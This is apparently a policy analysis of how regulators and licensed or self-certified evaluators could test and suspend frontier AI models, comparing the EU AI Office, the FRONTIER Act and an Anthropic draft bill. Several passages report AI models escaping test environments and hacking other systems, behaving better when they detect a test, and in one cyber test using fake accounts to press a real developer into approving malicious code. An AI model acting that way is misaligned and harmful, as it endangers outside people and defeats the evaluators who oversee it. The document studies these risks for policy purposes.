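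A regulator needs staff who can test a model at its strongest, including with fine-tuning and tools. Otherwise it has to trust the developer's own results. It also needs a legal right of access to the model, often without its safeguards, because the public version may refuse the questions testers need to ask. Without that right, it can test only what developers choose to hand over. The law has to set a deadline for the decision, define how much danger is too much, and specify how sure the regulator must be. The regulator then needs the power to act on its finding, and the developer needs somewhere to appeal.

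### The public bodies

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal position. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 staff in the office, but they covered all its work, including policy and administration.

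The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as this December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such testing as research, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission's powers don't cover some of the incidents that worry it most.

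The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The department created it in June 2025 by reorganising the US AI Safety Institute, and gave it the job of testing models under voluntary agreements and writing guidelines. It couldn't demand a model or stop a release. Congress had allowed the earlier institute up to $10 million in 2024, about a seventh of the cost of renting chips for one training run of 10^26 operations.

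In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53, and the attorney general can sue developers who break the law. Recommendations the governor released in November would go much further, letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

California has also passed two laws on outside reviewers, summarised in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved verifiers, with approval criteria due by May 1, 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or auditor. Ziosi et al. conclude in their Carnegie report that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

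| Body | Staff or money | Can it get access to a model? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its tasks | Yes, by law | Yes, in the EU market |
| CAISI, as set up in 2025 | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Only if the developer agrees | No |
| California | Existing agencies share the work | No, it receives reports | Not yet |
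| New York | First full-time employee in September 2026; a levy on developers | No, it receives reports | No, but the state can seek fines |

The size of a team from METR, the evaluator mentioned earlier, gives a rough idea of how many people a review takes. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have. If a team of six needed eight weeks to review one model, the 60 models above the low threshold in the screening example would keep about 63 evaluators busy all year, half as many people as the whole AI Office had in 2025. The 15 models above the high threshold would need about 16.

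Reviewing companies takes fewer people than reviewing every model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for example, took part in a single pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But an assessment of a company's practices can miss a problem in a particular model.

### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the technical work to private "independent verification organizations". The text from the U.S. House requires each one to get a licence from the Under Secretary for AI Security. An applicant would have to submit its testing methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with new technology, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. An organization could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. It could also lose it if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately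 protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

Only the very large developers would have to hire a verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records and talk to staff, and its report would have to describe any limits on its access. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether they were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

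Under the bill, a model passes if its precautions are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, so it would pass if it were worth $2 billion to its users. A verifier would therefore have to estimate economic benefits as well as dangers, and specialists in biological weapons or hacking have no particular skill at estimating the benefits.

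The developer would still choose its verifier, much as companies choose their accountants. The licence and the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment at any time would partly offset this conflict of interest. But the bill would shield verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. That would make verifiers easier to recruit, but losing the licence would be almost the only penalty for careless work.

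The duty to hire a verifier would begin at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed one that could take on a client. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. The sponsors seem to have anticipated a shortage, since Congress's auditors would have to report every year on how many verifiers exist and how much work they can take.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page text would require outside evaluators to assess the most powerful models every 180 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The penalties and budget were still in brackets or blank.

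Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves as fit for the work. The department could never set standards for them, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. A laboratory could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

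To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington. The department would have to show, independently of any evaluator's findings, a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. An order would initially last 45 days.

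| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations with a federal licence | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| Who suspends a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When a judge reviews the case | After a final order | Before any suspension |
| What the judge decides | Whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful | Whether the evidence justifies an order |
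| First suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |

The two texts require similar levels of danger before anyone can stop a model, so the main difference is who acts first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model on a preliminary finding, without warning if the danger was urgent enough. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The suspension would lapse after 45 days, and a developer that waited until the tenth day to request a hearing might not get a decision until day 40. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review the suspension only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding.

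### The objections and Anthropic's answer

Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that, under the draft, the court must consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Nat Purser of AVERI argues that a federal law that displaces state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research.

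Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to suspend a model first and argue about it afterwards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he adds that the government would probably get information from inside a laboratory only through an evaluator the laboratory had chosen.

A spokesperson first defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then gave a longer answer, which Mowshowitz quotes. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody uses the power when it is needed. He promised to revise the wording on state laws, partly to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators.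 He made no such promise about the court procedure, but said the company would keep discussing it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the company could have handled the draft better.

Whether a judge should review a suspension before it takes effect depends partly on how often the Commerce Department would be right. Suppose that suspending a model costs its developer and users $20 million a day, and that a model as dangerous as the department alleges would cause $100 million of expected harm a day. Suspending the model while the court considers the case is then worthwhile if the department is right more than 20% of the time. A competent department would easily exceed that rate, but one that used the power to punish a company it disliked might not.

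That reasoning doesn't justify self-certification. Anthropic could ask for a judge to protect it from a hostile administration and still accept licensed evaluators. The best argument against licensing is that a hostile official could withhold licences from evaluators who reached unwelcome conclusions. The FRONTIER Act limits this risk by listing the grounds for revoking a licence and providing for expert panels to advise on it. The draft would give the public no assurance that an evaluator was competent.

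### Can evaluations carry the decision?

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). Their best guess in October was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

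A regulator could reach opposite decisions on that evidence, depending on the standard of proof. The developer wins if it only has to show that the model is probably safe, but it probably loses if it has to make the regulator 90% or 99% sure, as the earlier formulas imply for severe harms. If the regulator clears a model mainly because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, that decision may not hold for the next model.

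The review relied entirely on a document that Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions. Under the later arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis by METR's six staff, but it can still redact evidence, as it did in the October assessment described earlier. METR reports that Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check a decision. The FRONTIER Act partly solves this by giving officials the unredacted reports.

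Evaluations can also come out very close to a cutoff. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In its private report, the company put the central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a law imposed duties at a factor of two, a developer could report 1.97 and avoid them. The law would need a rule for such cases, for example that the duties apply unless the whole range of plausible estimates is below two.

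Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research can no longer tell its models apart because the models all score too near the top, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters for dangerous material) that it hadn't noticed earlier. A reviewer who relies on a company's own monitoring will also miss the problems it fails to detect.

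### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz discussed in November, reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may do this more than the company believes.

In the screening example, the high threshold flagged 15 models, 5 of them dangerous. If the review catches 90% of dangerous models, about 5% of the models it clears are dangerous. If half of the dangerous models it would otherwise catch detect the test and behave well, the review catches only 45%, and about 22% of the models it clears are dangerous.

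Experts can disagree about what the same model's behaviour shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to awareness of being tested. A regulator deciding whether to lift duties from those newer models would need to settle that question.

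The incident also shows why the number of test runs matters. If a model misbehaves in 9 of 43 runs, an evaluator who makes only five runs has about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong, assuming the runs are independent. For rarer behaviour, a useful approximation is

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

where n is the number of runs without a failure and the confidence level is 95%. It takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a failure rate above 1%, and even that assumes the model behaves the same way outside the test. Laws that require an "evaluation" without specifying how thorough it must be leave this choice to whoever pays for the runs.

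All this is another reason to let reviews add duties more readily than remove them. For now, a clean result shouldn't end the duty to guard a powerful model against theft or to monitor it.

### The dispute over discretion

Case-by-case judgement lets officials fit a restriction to the danger, which a compute threshold can't do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could restrict a single use of a model, or one group of users, instead of suspending the whole model. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, and answer within 14 days if a developer asked for it to be lifted.

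But case-by-case judgement takes time. If the law sets no deadline, an understaffed office can leave a developer waiting indefinitely. If the law does set one, it must also specify what happens when the office misses it. Suspensions under the FRONTIER Act lapse in that case, which protects developers from indefinite orders but could put a dangerous model back on the market.

A reviewer can also become too close to the companies it reviews. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks independence, has too few staff and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. It quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. METR has harshly criticised Anthropic's report, which suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. The point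 about authority is harder to answer, because voluntary access lasts only as long as the company allows it. Moving the work to a government wouldn't remove the ties, since agencies hire from the same small group of experts.

Political pressure is a risk even if the testers are independent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official. Mowshowitz writes that the US government has already taken down one model, Claude Fable 5, in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with allies. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects the company's experience with a "capricious executive branch", but he also considers the draft self-interested.

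Officials may also treat similar models differently, which is easier to notice when they publish their methods and reasons. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to apply any relevant methods the Secretary has published before making a formal finding, but it doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. Requiring the Secretary to publish methods within a year would close this gap and take little effort.

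### Limits on delegation and judicial review

In the United States, Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power, but the Supreme Court rarely strikes down a law for lacking one. In practice, agencies are limited more by the need for clear authority from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance, as the Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). An agency with only the power to collect compute notices couldn't safely claim a power to ban models. Private verifiers can advise officials, but under a line of cases that includes *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), Congress can't let them impose binding rules on an industry. The FRONTIER Act fits this limit, since the verifier refers a danger and the Secretary decides.

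American judges have interpreted statutes without deferring to agencies since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). A court would therefore decide for itself what "imminent" means in the FRONTIER Act. In reviewing the evidence, it would ask only whether the Secretary had considered the relevant facts and explained the decision reasonably. Anthropic's draft would have the judge decide the technical question too. That gives officials less room for abuse, but it shifts the need for technical expertise to a court that has no evaluators of its own.

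The EU's treaties let the Commission amend only the "non-essential" elements of a law by delegated act. It can change the 10^25 threshold this way, but not the basic purpose of the systemic-risk rules. Under the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, EU institutions also cannot give outside bodies wide discretion, although a 2014 judgment allows them to delegate precisely defined powers that courts can review. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the limit on outside bodies matters mainly if the EU wants outside evaluators to make the decisions themselves.

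A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul a Commission decision, and the courts can also cancel or change a fine. On complex technical questions, the courts look for manifest errors, but they also check that the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, and a judgment often takes more than a year. In both systems, judges can stop a regulator from ignoring a test result or acting without reasons, but they can do little if the test itself is poor.

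### What a weak regulator should do

Suppose a regulator can carry out 15 reviews a year, and the low threshold flags 60 models, 9 of them dangerous. The table compares the regulator's choices, assuming that reviews clear 95% of harmless models and that under a pure filter no heavy duties apply to unreviewed models.

| Choice | Reviews | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models burdened |
|---|---|---|---|
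| Review 15 of the 60 at random | 15 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Raise the threshold so that it flags 15 | 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep the low threshold and review the 15 most worrying | 15 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Send all 60 to outside evaluators | 60 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Let the number decide alone | 0 | 9 | 51 |

The third row is based on the assumption that the 15 most worrying models include 6 of the 9 dangerous ones. The regulator could pick the 15 by combining compute with cheap benchmarks, intended uses and security reports. If this method identifies dangerous models better than compute alone, the regulator should narrow the list of models it reviews but leave the legal threshold low. Developers would still notify it about the other models, and it could review them if new evidence appeared.

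The fourth row assumes that outside evaluators recognise 70% of dangerous models, compared with 90% for the regulator. If competition for clients pushed their rate below 60%, outside evaluators would catch fewer dangerous models than the regulator would with its own 15 reviews. A regulator that uses them should therefore choose the evaluator for each developer, pay for the work from a levy, and repeat some of the tests itself. It would need fewer technical staff for this than for 60 reviews, but it would still need some. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still learning what evaluators do.

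A regulator with no competent staff and no evaluators it trusts should use the compute threshold as the deciding test, but only for light duties such as registration and basic security, not for bans. New York is close to this situation. Its office could start by checking that companies have registered and reported, and use the levy to hire people who can assess the reports.
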